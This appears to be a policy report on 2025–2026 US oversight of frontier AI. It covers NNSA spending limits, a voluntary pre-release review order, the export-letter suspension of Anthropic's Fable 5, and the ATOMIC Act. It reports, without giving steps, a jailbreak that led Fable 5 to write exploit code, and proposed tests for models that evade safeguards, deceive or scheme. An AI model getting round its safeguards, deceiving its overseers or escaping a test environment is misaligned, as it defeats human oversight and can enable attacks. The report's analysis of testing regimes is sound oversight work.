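Congress had passed no compulsory testing law by the end of 2025, so the laboratories' work on commercial models still depended on companies' consent and existing budgets. On November 24, President Trump ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission, a national program to speed up science with AI. The order adds almost nothing to the department's power to test companies' models for danger. On December 18, he signed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026. Section 3117 of that act limits what the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) may spend on AI, which affects who can pay for such tests at a weapons laboratory.

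### What the Genesis order requires

Trump's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025) directed the Secretary of Energy to build an "American Science and Security Platform" that would connect the laboratories' supercomputers to cloud computers, federal scientific datasets, AI models for particular sciences and automated laboratories. Researchers would use it to train models and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and run parts of experiments. The Department of Energy set a goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

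| Deadline | Task for the Secretary of Energy |
| --- | --- |
| January 23, 2026 (60 days) | List at least 20 national challenges in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors |
| February 22, 2026 (90 days) | Identify the computers available, including those of industry partners |
| March 24, 2026 (120 days) | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add others |
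| July 22, 2026 (240 days) | Review which laboratories can run experiments that AI directs |
| August 21, 2026 (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
| November 24, 2026, then every year | Report to the president on progress and partnerships |

Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, directs the mission, according to the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*. He cannot give orders to NNSA's contractors, but NNSA joined quickly. A week after the order, it asked AI companies and other "innovators" how it could build AI into its critical operations, according to *NNSA requests info on AI capabilities in national security* (2025) in ExchangeMonitor, a trade newsletter on the nuclear weapons complex. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, who had sponsored the House version of the Department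 of Energy AI Act as a congressman, called the request "a critical step", according to the agency.

NNSA (2026) presented a flight test vehicle called Aires Tide as the first tangible demonstration of the platform. The three weapons laboratories and NNSA's Kansas City plant developed it with AI, 3D printing and two supercomputers, Venado and El Capitan. In May 2026 they tested the vehicle, rather than the AI, by dropping it twice from 32,000 feet over an Army site in Utah. NNSA claimed that the method was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing, but did not name the project it used for comparison.

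### Whether Genesis covers dangerous models

Trump did not ask the department to test whether a company's model could help someone build a weapon, attack a network or deceive its operator. The order's "Evaluation and Reporting" section covers the platform's progress. FASST, the closest forerunner of Genesis, had similar plans for data, computers and models, but the senators behind it paired it with a program to evaluate AI risks, which Genesis lacks.

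The order does treat companies as partners, and it requires the Secretary to write standard agreements for them, including cooperative research agreements (CRADAs), user agreements, and data- and model-sharing agreements. The Secretary must also set policies on who owns inventions and how to protect trade secrets, and vet outsiders who want to use the platform. A company that shares a model under these terms is lending it for research, and it would also have to agree before the laboratory could test the same copy for dangerous abilities.

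The requirement to keep the platform secure provides a narrower basis for testing. The Secretary must apply federal cybersecurity and supply chain standards, so a laboratory could reasonably check a commercial model for hidden flaws before connecting it to sensitive data. That check would not show whether the model could help a terrorist. The Department of Energy's AI web page lists adversarial testing separately from Genesis.

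Genesis can go ahead without a new statute because Trump told the department to use existing law and available money, but a statute would make Genesis harder for a later president to cancel. The Senate Energy Committee's bill to authorize FASST died in January 2025. In April 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a broad AI bill, *H. R. 8516* (2026), which went to seven House committees. The contents list published by Congress includes a section on an Energy Department AI research program, the same name as the program Congress created in 2020. Renewing that program would support research on AI safety but would not require companies to submit models.

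The administration has put its effort into science projects. In July 2026 the White House announced plans to invest $5 billion in Genesis across several agencies, and the department chose 278 projects involving 342 institutions, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026). The bill in the title is the ATOMIC Act, which would have NNSA evaluate models for nuclear risks.

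### What section 3117 limits

*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117* (text in AGORA) lets NNSA spend money on AI only to support its "nuclear security missions". The limit covers money to research or develop AI, to run a program that develops or manages uses of AI, or to build, buy or maintain the associated computers and infrastructure.

The limit began in fiscal 2026 and applies to "any subsequent fiscal year", so it continues until Congress changes it. It also covers money "otherwise made available" to NNSA, so the agency cannot avoid it by using funds from another law. The same defense act moved the surrounding nuclear provisions to title 10 of the U.S. Code, where the section is now section 6340.

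Congress did not define "nuclear security missions" in the section. The Congressional Research Service lists NNSA's work as maintaining the nuclear stockpile, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, responding to nuclear and radiological emergencies, and supplying reactors and fuel to the Navy. The law that created NNSA has a longer list, including reducing the global danger from weapons of mass destruction and supporting American leadership in science. A lawyer arguing that NNSA could spend money on biological tests would start with that list. But the limit includes the word "nuclear," which would exclude very little if every mission on the longer list counted.

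It is also unclear whether testing a company's model counts as AI research and development. A laboratory could describe the work as a study of a weapons threat that happens to involve software. That argument gets weaker if the laboratory builds automated tests or buys computers to run the model, because the limit expressly covers computers.

Congress added two exceptions, which it wrote as rules for interpreting the limit:

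- **Programs elsewhere.** The limit does not prevent another part of the Energy Department, or another federal agency, from establishing an "enduring" national security program of AI research and development.
- **Outside customers.** NNSA's resources, including its laboratories, may support such a program or activity for an entity that is not part of the Energy Department. The customer must pay the full cost, including infrastructure and utilities, and the work must not interfere with the laboratory's nuclear mission.

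The first exception neither creates nor funds a program. The second resembles the ordinary rule that an outside customer pays the full cost, but it changes what a CRADA can do. Suppose a company and Los Alamos plan a $2 million joint biological test, and the laboratory would normally contribute half in staff time and equipment. If the test is not part of NNSA's nuclear mission, NNSA's money cannot cover that $1 million, so the company or another agency would have to pay it.

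### Why Congress wrote the limit

The section does not state its purpose, so its history and wording are the best evidence of it. The Senate Armed Services Committee included a section with the same title in its bill, the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which it reported on July 15, 2025. Trump signed the Genesis order more than four months later, so the committee was not reacting to it.

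The committee was probably trying to protect the nuclear budget. Earlier that month, Congress had given NNSA $115 million to speed up its nuclear missions with AI, and lawmakers had reason to keep that money from going elsewhere. The two conditions on outside customers fit this explanation because they prevent other people's AI work from taking money or laboratory time from the weapons program. Congress also authorized nearly $26 billion for the agency in the final act, about $700 million more than the White House had requested, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Trump signs NDAA that authorizes $26 billion in NNSA funding* (2025).

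The drafters may also have had a particular project in mind. Both exceptions use the phrase "enduring national security artificial intelligence research and development program," which suggests that someone was proposing such a permanent program and that the committee did not want NNSA to pay for it.

Nothing in the section suggests that Congress objected to testing commercial models. While the defense bill was pending, Salem (2025) reported in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* that NNSA was working with Anthropic, and Congress could have barred such work by name but did not.

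### Three tests at Los Alamos

If a company agrees to let Los Alamos test its unreleased model for nuclear, biological and cyber dangers, the laboratory needs legal authority for each test and money it may lawfully spend on that test. Officials have reason to be careful with the money, because the Antideficiency Act forbids federal employees to spend more than Congress has made available.

NNSA can pay to test whether a chatbot can correct a flawed bomb design, because the test directly serves one of its missions, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. NNSA could also split the cost with the company under a CRADA, or the Commerce Department could pay.

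Any computers that NNSA buys for the test remain subject to the limit. If Los Alamos buys a $5 million cluster with NNSA money to run the model, it cannot later lend the cluster to biologists for free. An outside customer would have to pay for the time, and the laboratory would need to track the hours and electricity used.

NNSA probably cannot pay to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, for example by culturing a dangerous virus, because that threat, though it may be serious, is not nuclear. Los Alamos announced its biology study with OpenAI in 2024, before the limit existed, so that project does not show what NNSA may fund now.

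The Commerce Department, the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security could pay the full cost if its work were part of an "enduring" national security program or activity. CAISI's testing might not qualify on a strict reading, because no statute establishes CAISI. But CAISI has outlasted a change of administration, which is probably enough for its testing to count as enduring.

The spending limit creates a problem for the 2024 memorandum between Commerce and Energy, under which the two departments share biological testing and each pays its own costs. If Energy does its share at Los Alamos with NNSA money, it now appears to break the limit. Commerce could reimburse the laboratory, or the departments could move the work to a civilian laboratory such as Pacific Northwest. The civilian laboratory would need its own funds and, for secret questions, a suitable classified facility.

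The company could probably also pay. It is an "entity" outside the department, although a single test before a product release does not seem like an enduring national security program. The better argument is that the limit does not apply to the company's money, because Congress limited funds for NNSA and the company would cover the whole cost.

Whether NNSA can pay to test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks depends on the target. It can pay to learn whether a model could break into the networks that hold warhead designs or the control systems at a plant that handles plutonium, since protecting them supports the nuclear mission. It cannot easily justify paying to learn whether the model could rob a bank. A general hacking test is a less clear case, because the same skills work against both kinds of target. NNSA could justify paying for a test built around copies of its own systems,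 but it would be safer to have a customer such as the Defense Department pay for a broad benchmark of hacking ability.

Commercial power plants and the electric grid are the Energy Department's concern but not NNSA's. The department's cybersecurity office is the natural customer for work in these areas, and section 3117 is least clear about that work.

### When the customer is another Energy Department office

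The exception for outside customers covers only an entity that is "not a component of the Department of Energy". The cybersecurity office and the Office of Science are components, so neither qualifies. On a strict reading, the Commerce Department could hire Los Alamos for a biological test, but the Office of Science could not, even at the same price.

Under the more permissive reading, the limit restricts only NNSA's funds, so the Office of Science can spend its own appropriations at Los Alamos without an exception. The first exception supports this reading, because Congress expressly left room for AI programs in other parts of the department. However, if the Office of Science uses a laboratory computer that NNSA money keeps running and doesn't pay its full share, part of NNSA's AI budget is supporting something other than a nuclear mission.

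The permissive reading seems better, provided that the other office pays in full. It fits the department's current practice, since its cybersecurity office pays for the AI testbeds at Sandia and Livermore. But those projects may have used money from earlier years, and an agency's practice does not determine what a statute means. The same question arises under Genesis whenever its director wants a weapons laboratory to use AI for medicine or semiconductors.

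| Who pays | Nuclear weapons help | Biological weapons help | Cyberattack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NNSA | Yes | Probably not | Yes for nuclear facilities and networks, doubtful for other targets |
| Another federal agency, at full cost | Yes | Yes, if the test is part of a lasting national security program | Yes, on the same condition |
| The company, at full cost | Yes | Probably | Probably |
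| Another Energy Department office | Yes | Unclear | Unclear, though the cybersecurity office already funds similar work |

Congress could remove the doubt by extending the exception from customers outside the Energy Department to any customer outside NNSA. A House Armed Services Committee draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill would instead let NNSA use "other transactions", flexible agreements that avoid many ordinary procurement rules. NNSA could then sign up AI companies faster, but these agreements alone would not let it spend its AI money on a biological test.

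## 2026: voluntary pre-release review under the June executive order

While Congress limited what the weapons laboratories could spend on AI, the White House set up a review of unreleased models that did not depend on those laboratories. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. He gave the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's codebreaking and cybersecurity agency. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law against a model that Anthropic had just released, which showed other developers that the government could act against a model without a testing statute.

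### From a 90-day draft to a 30-day order

The government already had early access to some models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give new models to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later did the same, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The Congressional Research Service noted that the 2024 agreements did not provide for publishing test results. Those agreements also left out several frontier developers.

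Officials wanted more oversight after April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organizations instead of releasing it to the public. The administration briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned order, and an early draft reportedly made review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Some officials publicly compared the idea to an "FDA for AI". By May the draft made review voluntary, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) noted that it expressly ruled out licensing.

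Trump was due to sign that draft on May 21 but called off the signing, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. The cancellation reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and the signed order allows 30. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the agencies must consult.

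### What the order asks of a developer

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days, until August 1, to build a classified benchmarking process that scores a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model scores high enough to be a "covered frontier model".

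The departments also had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

1. Ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", with protection for confidentiality and intellectual property.
3. Choose, together with the government, which trusted partners get early access.

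The review period can last up to 30 days, but a developer that offers two days would also qualify. The full period includes about 20 working days, which is enough for most outside evaluations under the European code of practice. The period ends when the developer releases the model to its first partners, which may be weeks before the public gets it, and the government has no stated right to keep testing in between. Trump did not specify whether testers get a version without safeguards, or whether developers have to fix the problems testers find.

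The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that is poor at hacking but excellent at virology would not be a covered frontier model, however dangerous it was. Because the threshold is secret, a company has to bring its model to the government to find out whether the model is above it.

Section 3(c) provides that "nothing in this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The clause limits only what agencies can create under section 3. Another section of the order expressly preserves the powers Congress has given agencies elsewhere, so an agency with its own licensing statute could still use that statute.

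### Where the Energy Department fits

Trump's order does not mention the Energy Department. The three lead departments must coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate", so they may bring in the national laboratories but don't have to. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the offices the company worked with while the administration developed its approach. The list includes the Treasury and Commerce departments and two White House offices, but not the Energy Department, unless the company counted that department's National Nuclear Security Administration among the "relevant national security agencies".

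The department did get a role three days later, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump directed the Secretary of Energy, the Secretary of Defense and two intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI technologies. That work could include joint testing and research. The memorandum seems to be mostly about protecting AI from theft and sabotage rather than testing whether a model can help someone build a bomb. A laboratory could cite it to support a joint test with a willing company, but the memorandum cannot expand the department's statutory powers or lift the limit on NNSA's AI spending.

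The laboratories still get access to unreleased models mainly through CAISI, under the 2024 memorandum and the TRAINS taskforce. Companies submit models under the June framework with use and nondisclosure terms, which might not allow the NSA or Treasury to pass a model to Livermore for nuclear testing. The administration has not published the framework, so people outside the process cannot tell whether the terms allow it.

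### How the review has run

OpenAI apparently went through a version of the review before the framework existed. On June 26 a developer announced that it had previewed its next models to the government. It said that, at the government's request, it would first release them to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, does not name the developer. It was probably OpenAI, because Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that OpenAI had called the government's reviews of its model unsustainable.

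An administration official announced in early August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), but it was still confidential in September. Neither the companies nor the government has to release results or even confirm that a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework.

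Without publication, outsiders cannot tell a company that skipped the review from one whose model did badly and went on sale anyway. This weakens the usual argument for voluntary schemes, that customers and investors will punish companies that stay out.

Iris Liu raised a different problem in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposed that the Defense Department use its contractor-run research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. The Energy Department's laboratories, which Liu's examples did not include, are the same kind of institution and would also qualify on that argument, though they can take a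 developer's money for a strategic partnership project.

### CAISI's budget, vacancies and reporting line

The Commerce Department center that has done most of the government's testing has an annual budget smaller than what Sandia spends in an average day. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gave the center's budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

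In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the center and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The center also stopped publishing its reports on how AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press in November that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center attention and money. No statute establishes the center, so the White House can change who the center reports to without asking Congress, although some members have proposed putting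 the center into law.

### How Fable 5 went off the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying system with fewer safeguards, was available only to selected cybersecurity partners. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick notified the company by letter that it needed a license to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

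The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Axios, the administration said that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had not responded seriously. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cited a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also resisted a request to pull Fable voluntarily.

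Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, and complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It later reported that several weaker models, including one from a Chinese developer, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. These are a company's tests of its own product. They show that other models could produce what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, but not how much more a skilled attacker could have got with the same method.

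The government published no tests of its own. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export control office, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members pressed him on who had done it, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If both accounts are right, Commerce restricted a model whose safeguards its own testers considered extraordinarily strong, although they may have reached that view only after June 12.

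### Whether using a chatbot is an export

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. Commerce regularly sends such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. A worldwide ban on access by any foreigner was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

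He cited two legal provisions. Under a section of the Export Administration Regulations, the bureau can require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. Neither provision mentions AI models, and Commerce has to overcome several obstacles to apply them.

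The model has to be a controlled item. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify that other item. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

Giving someone access must also count as an export. A user in Paris who types a question receives an answer but not the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of software as outside export control when no technology or source code is transferred. Members of Congress have proposed a Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests they think it lacks that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the bureau decided in 2016 that merely potential access to technology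 does not count as a release of it.

Commerce's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But buyers can also reverse engineer software, and the regulations don't treat giving an ordinary compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

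Alan Rozenshtein suggested another theory, that each answer might be controlled technology if it contains the necessary information about a controlled item. That avoids the question of release, because the user receives the answer. The theory would not support Lutnick's letter as written, since he restricted the models rather than particular answers. Officials would also have to know what a model will write before they could restrict it, as with the argument that a chatbot's bomb design is Restricted Data. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky.

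The military-intelligence rule fits especially badly because it covers certain users in certain countries, and Lutnick applied it to foreign users regardless of their country or occupation. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members, two from each party, asked him for the factual basis for his decision. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies.

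The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export license applications, which would have given the Energy Department a say. Kessler testified that an is-informed letter does not need their approval.

Commerce's legal case looks strong for controlling the transfer of weights abroad and weak for controlling the sale of answers over the internet. Even on the weaker point, a company might not win quickly. Willful violations of the export law carry up to 20 years in prison, so a company has to comply while it contests the controls. Congress also exempted export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the provisions people normally use to sue agencies. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. Commerce withdrew the controls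 a week later, which may have made the case moot.

### How the restriction ended

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to approved organizations. By Bove's account, the list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time". On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, citing the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day; the restriction had lasted 18 days.

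Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help the testers, quick reports of serious jailbreaks and computing power for government research. It presented these promises partly as an extension of work it had done for almost two years. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick had already noted a commitment by the company to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Nothing public shows that the promises were a legal condition of lifting the controls. However, Anthropic made them while its main product was off the market, and they cover much of what a compulsory testing law would require.

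### What a refusal could cost

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway. Declining the review is still legal, but Kessler, who controls export licenses, has publicly linked it to losing the right to sell, so a careful company would probably agree to the review.

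Taking part does not protect a company either. In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic worked with the US government, the British AI Security Institute and private testers to attack the model's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. Commerce still acted three days after the release. The June order does not promise that a reviewed model can stay on sale.

The threat is weaker for developers that publish their weights. The export regulations exempt software that is already widely available, so a letter sent after publication would probably have little effect. The government can still press a company that sells access from its own servers to switch a model off.

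Government contracts add to the pressure. The supply-chain-risk label that the Defense Department gave Anthropic earlier in 2026 bars defense contractors from using its technology. Bove noted that Anthropic still relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to go public, and that open hostility with the administration could disrupt the offering. Under the June framework, officials also help choose a model's first customers, but the order sets no criteria for the choice. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

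### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of major AI companies signed an accord on self-regulation, which he called morally binding. The companies promised strong internal controls to monitor what their models can do, internal teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. They agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026, and the committee is to meet by January 31, 2027 to review compliance, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) on the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

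None of those commitments involves a government laboratory. The companies hire the auditors, can limit what the auditors see, and can dismiss them. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Breaking the accord carries no legal penalty. An auditor that works inside a company all year may still learn more than the NSA does in 30 days, particularly about models the company uses internally and never releases.

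In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argued that the appointment reflects an effort to treat model safety as a national security matter, handled with discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

### Arguments for firmer law and for voluntary review

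When Trump signed the order, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily". Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (2026). The Congressional Research Service warned that major developers may decline to take part and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

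Some of the largest developers also want legislation. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI called for mandatory pre-release testing of the most powerful models by CAISI. Anthropic, in its statement on the Fable letter, supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts. The Decoder observed that compulsory reviews would favor large, well-funded companies and could shut out cheap Chinese models. That is a reason to look closely at any bill the companies support, but it does not answer their point that the present arrangement has no rules.

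Victoria Espinel, chief executive of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, praised the order's "voluntary and phased approach", which gives priority to fixing weaknesses in critical infrastructure, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). A voluntary scheme can also start quickly, since it needs no statute, and agencies can change the tests as models improve. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

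*The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the government having any power to shut models down. It argues that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, and that the government should not have a kill switch it can use whenever somebody reports one. A law that set clear criteria for shutdowns would not satisfy this objection, because the government would still have that power.

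Commerce has already used a power to shut down AI models, under a broad reading of a 2018 statute, so rejecting a new law would not remove that power. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, called for a standard evaluation process with remedies in proportion to the problem. For Fable 5, that might have meant a patch and a deadline. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argued that only Congress can bind the next administration as well as this one. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, also wanted Congress to define the power. Congress would have to say when Commerce may still use export letters, because otherwise a developer could pass every test and still lose its market three days later.

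## July to December 2026: the ATOMIC Act and the rival plans in Congress

In July 2026, House members introduced two bills that would have outsiders examine frontier models. Under the ATOMIC Act (H.R. 9965), the nuclear weapons agency NNSA would test the largest developers' models for nuclear dangers. Under the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), licensed private firms would assess those developers. More plans followed in the autumn, several centered on the Commerce Department. None had become law by the start of December, and this Congress was due to end in early January 2027.

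### The nuclear evaluation program

Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the ATOMIC Act on July 27. Its official title directs NNSA "through the Secretary of Energy" to establish an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program (U.S. Congress, *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act*, 2026). Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) also described both the Secretary and NNSA as responsible for the program.

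Naming NNSA fixes a weakness in S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which assigns testing to the Secretary of Energy without mentioning the agency. NNSA already directs the contractors that run the weapons laboratories, so the physicists who hold the classified answer keys would work for the agency that runs the program.

According to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the national laboratories would test whether a model generates sensitive nuclear information, gets around its safeguards, deceives people or acts unpredictably in high-stakes settings. The program would also develop containment protocols, ways to reduce the risks it finds, and technical standards. Within a year, the department would report to Congress on the trends, capabilities and risks it had observed and on whether more legislation was needed, then update the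 report annually until the program ended after seven years.

The program also fits the limit that Congress put on NNSA's AI spending in 2025, because testing models for nuclear risks serves a nuclear security mission. NNSA could therefore pay for the tests without an outside customer. The sponsors' account gives no dollar figure, and without new money the tests would compete for funds with NNSA's other nuclear work. The program would not make biological tests easier to fund.

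### What counts as an "AI nuclear incident"

The bill's central definition has five parts, as Deseret News (2026) listed them from the text:

- A model generates technical information, instructions or assistance that may help someone unlawfully develop, acquire or use a nuclear weapon or nuclear material.
- A model generates Restricted Data.
- Someone loses control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities.
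- A foreign terrorist organization or foreign adversary gains unauthorized access to "such a system", manipulates it or interferes with it.
- A model engages in scheming that relates to nuclear weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles.

The second item could matter outside the testing program. Lawyers disagree on whether a model's answer can be Restricted Data when nobody copied it from a secret document. By defining an incident as a model *generating* Restricted Data, Congress would be assuming that it can. The definition would not change what the Atomic Energy Act prohibits, but a prosecutor could cite it as evidence of how Congress understands that law. The definition also leaves open whether a confident but wrong bomb design counts.

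Loss of control has a narrower meaning in the ATOMIC Act than in S. 2938, where it covers almost any AI system that departs from its instructions. In the ATOMIC Act, it means losing control of the weapons, material or facilities. A chatbot that ignores a formatting request would not qualify, and neither would an AI agent that broke out of a test environment and hacked a company with no nuclear connection.

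The fourth item is harder to interpret. If "such a system" means the AI system, a Chinese theft of a developer's model weights would be a nuclear incident regardless of how much weapons information the model could provide. That reading seems likely, since NNSA would want to know that a foreign government could use the model without safeguards.

### Which developers it would cover

The bill has two thresholds. It defines advanced AI by training compute, using the same figure as S. 2938, 10^26 operations. Deseret News reported this as operations "per second", which must be a mistake because no computer is anywhere near that fast.

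The other threshold is an investment of at least $2 billion in AI development over the previous five years. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs described the law as applying only to developers that had invested that much, while Deseret News presented spending and compute as alternatives. A startup that trained a very large model on $1 billion of investors' money would be exempt under the description from Jacobs's office but covered under the newspaper's.

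Deseret News named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as companies that have probably used that much compute. A spending test has an advantage over a compute test because it still covers a developer that learns to train equally capable models with less computing. But it depends on accounting, so a cloud company that trains few models of its own might have to take part if data centers and chips count as "AI development."

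When asked about developers too small to be covered, Andrew Caprio, a military legislative assistant to Maloy, pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. He said it had put millions of questions to American models and trained on the answers, so testing the leading models would in effect test their imitators. His argument is reasonable for the models' abilities, but an imitator may not refuse the same requests, and its developer can train it on nuclear information from other sources. A good result for Claude's safeguards would therefore be weak evidence that an imitator is safe.

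### What happens to a company that refuses

The bill would require the developers it covers to provide "secure access" and the technical information needed for a meaningful evaluation. Neither the sponsors' account nor the Deseret News report mentions a fine, a criminal penalty or a ban on releasing an untested model. Caprio told the newspaper that the bill creates a relationship with large developers and is "not putting guardrails on it", and that guardrails are a matter for later discussion, but Jacobs called its provisions "common-sense guardrails". S. 2938, by contrast, has a section headed "Obligation to participate; enforcement and penalties".

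The ATOMIC Act therefore appears to create a legal duty with no specific penalty for breaking it. The Justice Department could still sue for an order that the company comply, but a judge would first have to decide that the government may bring such a suit without an express provision for it. The Energy Department's subpoena powers could also help, since a court would more readily enforce a demand for records once Congress had assigned the department to evaluate models. Those powers cover only functions under particular statutes, so the drafters would need to connect the program to them.

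Outside pressure might do more than either. The Commerce Department has shown that it can take a model off the market with an export letter, and federal agencies can stop buying from a company. If a company openly refused to obey a statute, officials would have a better reason to take these steps than Anthropic gave them in June.

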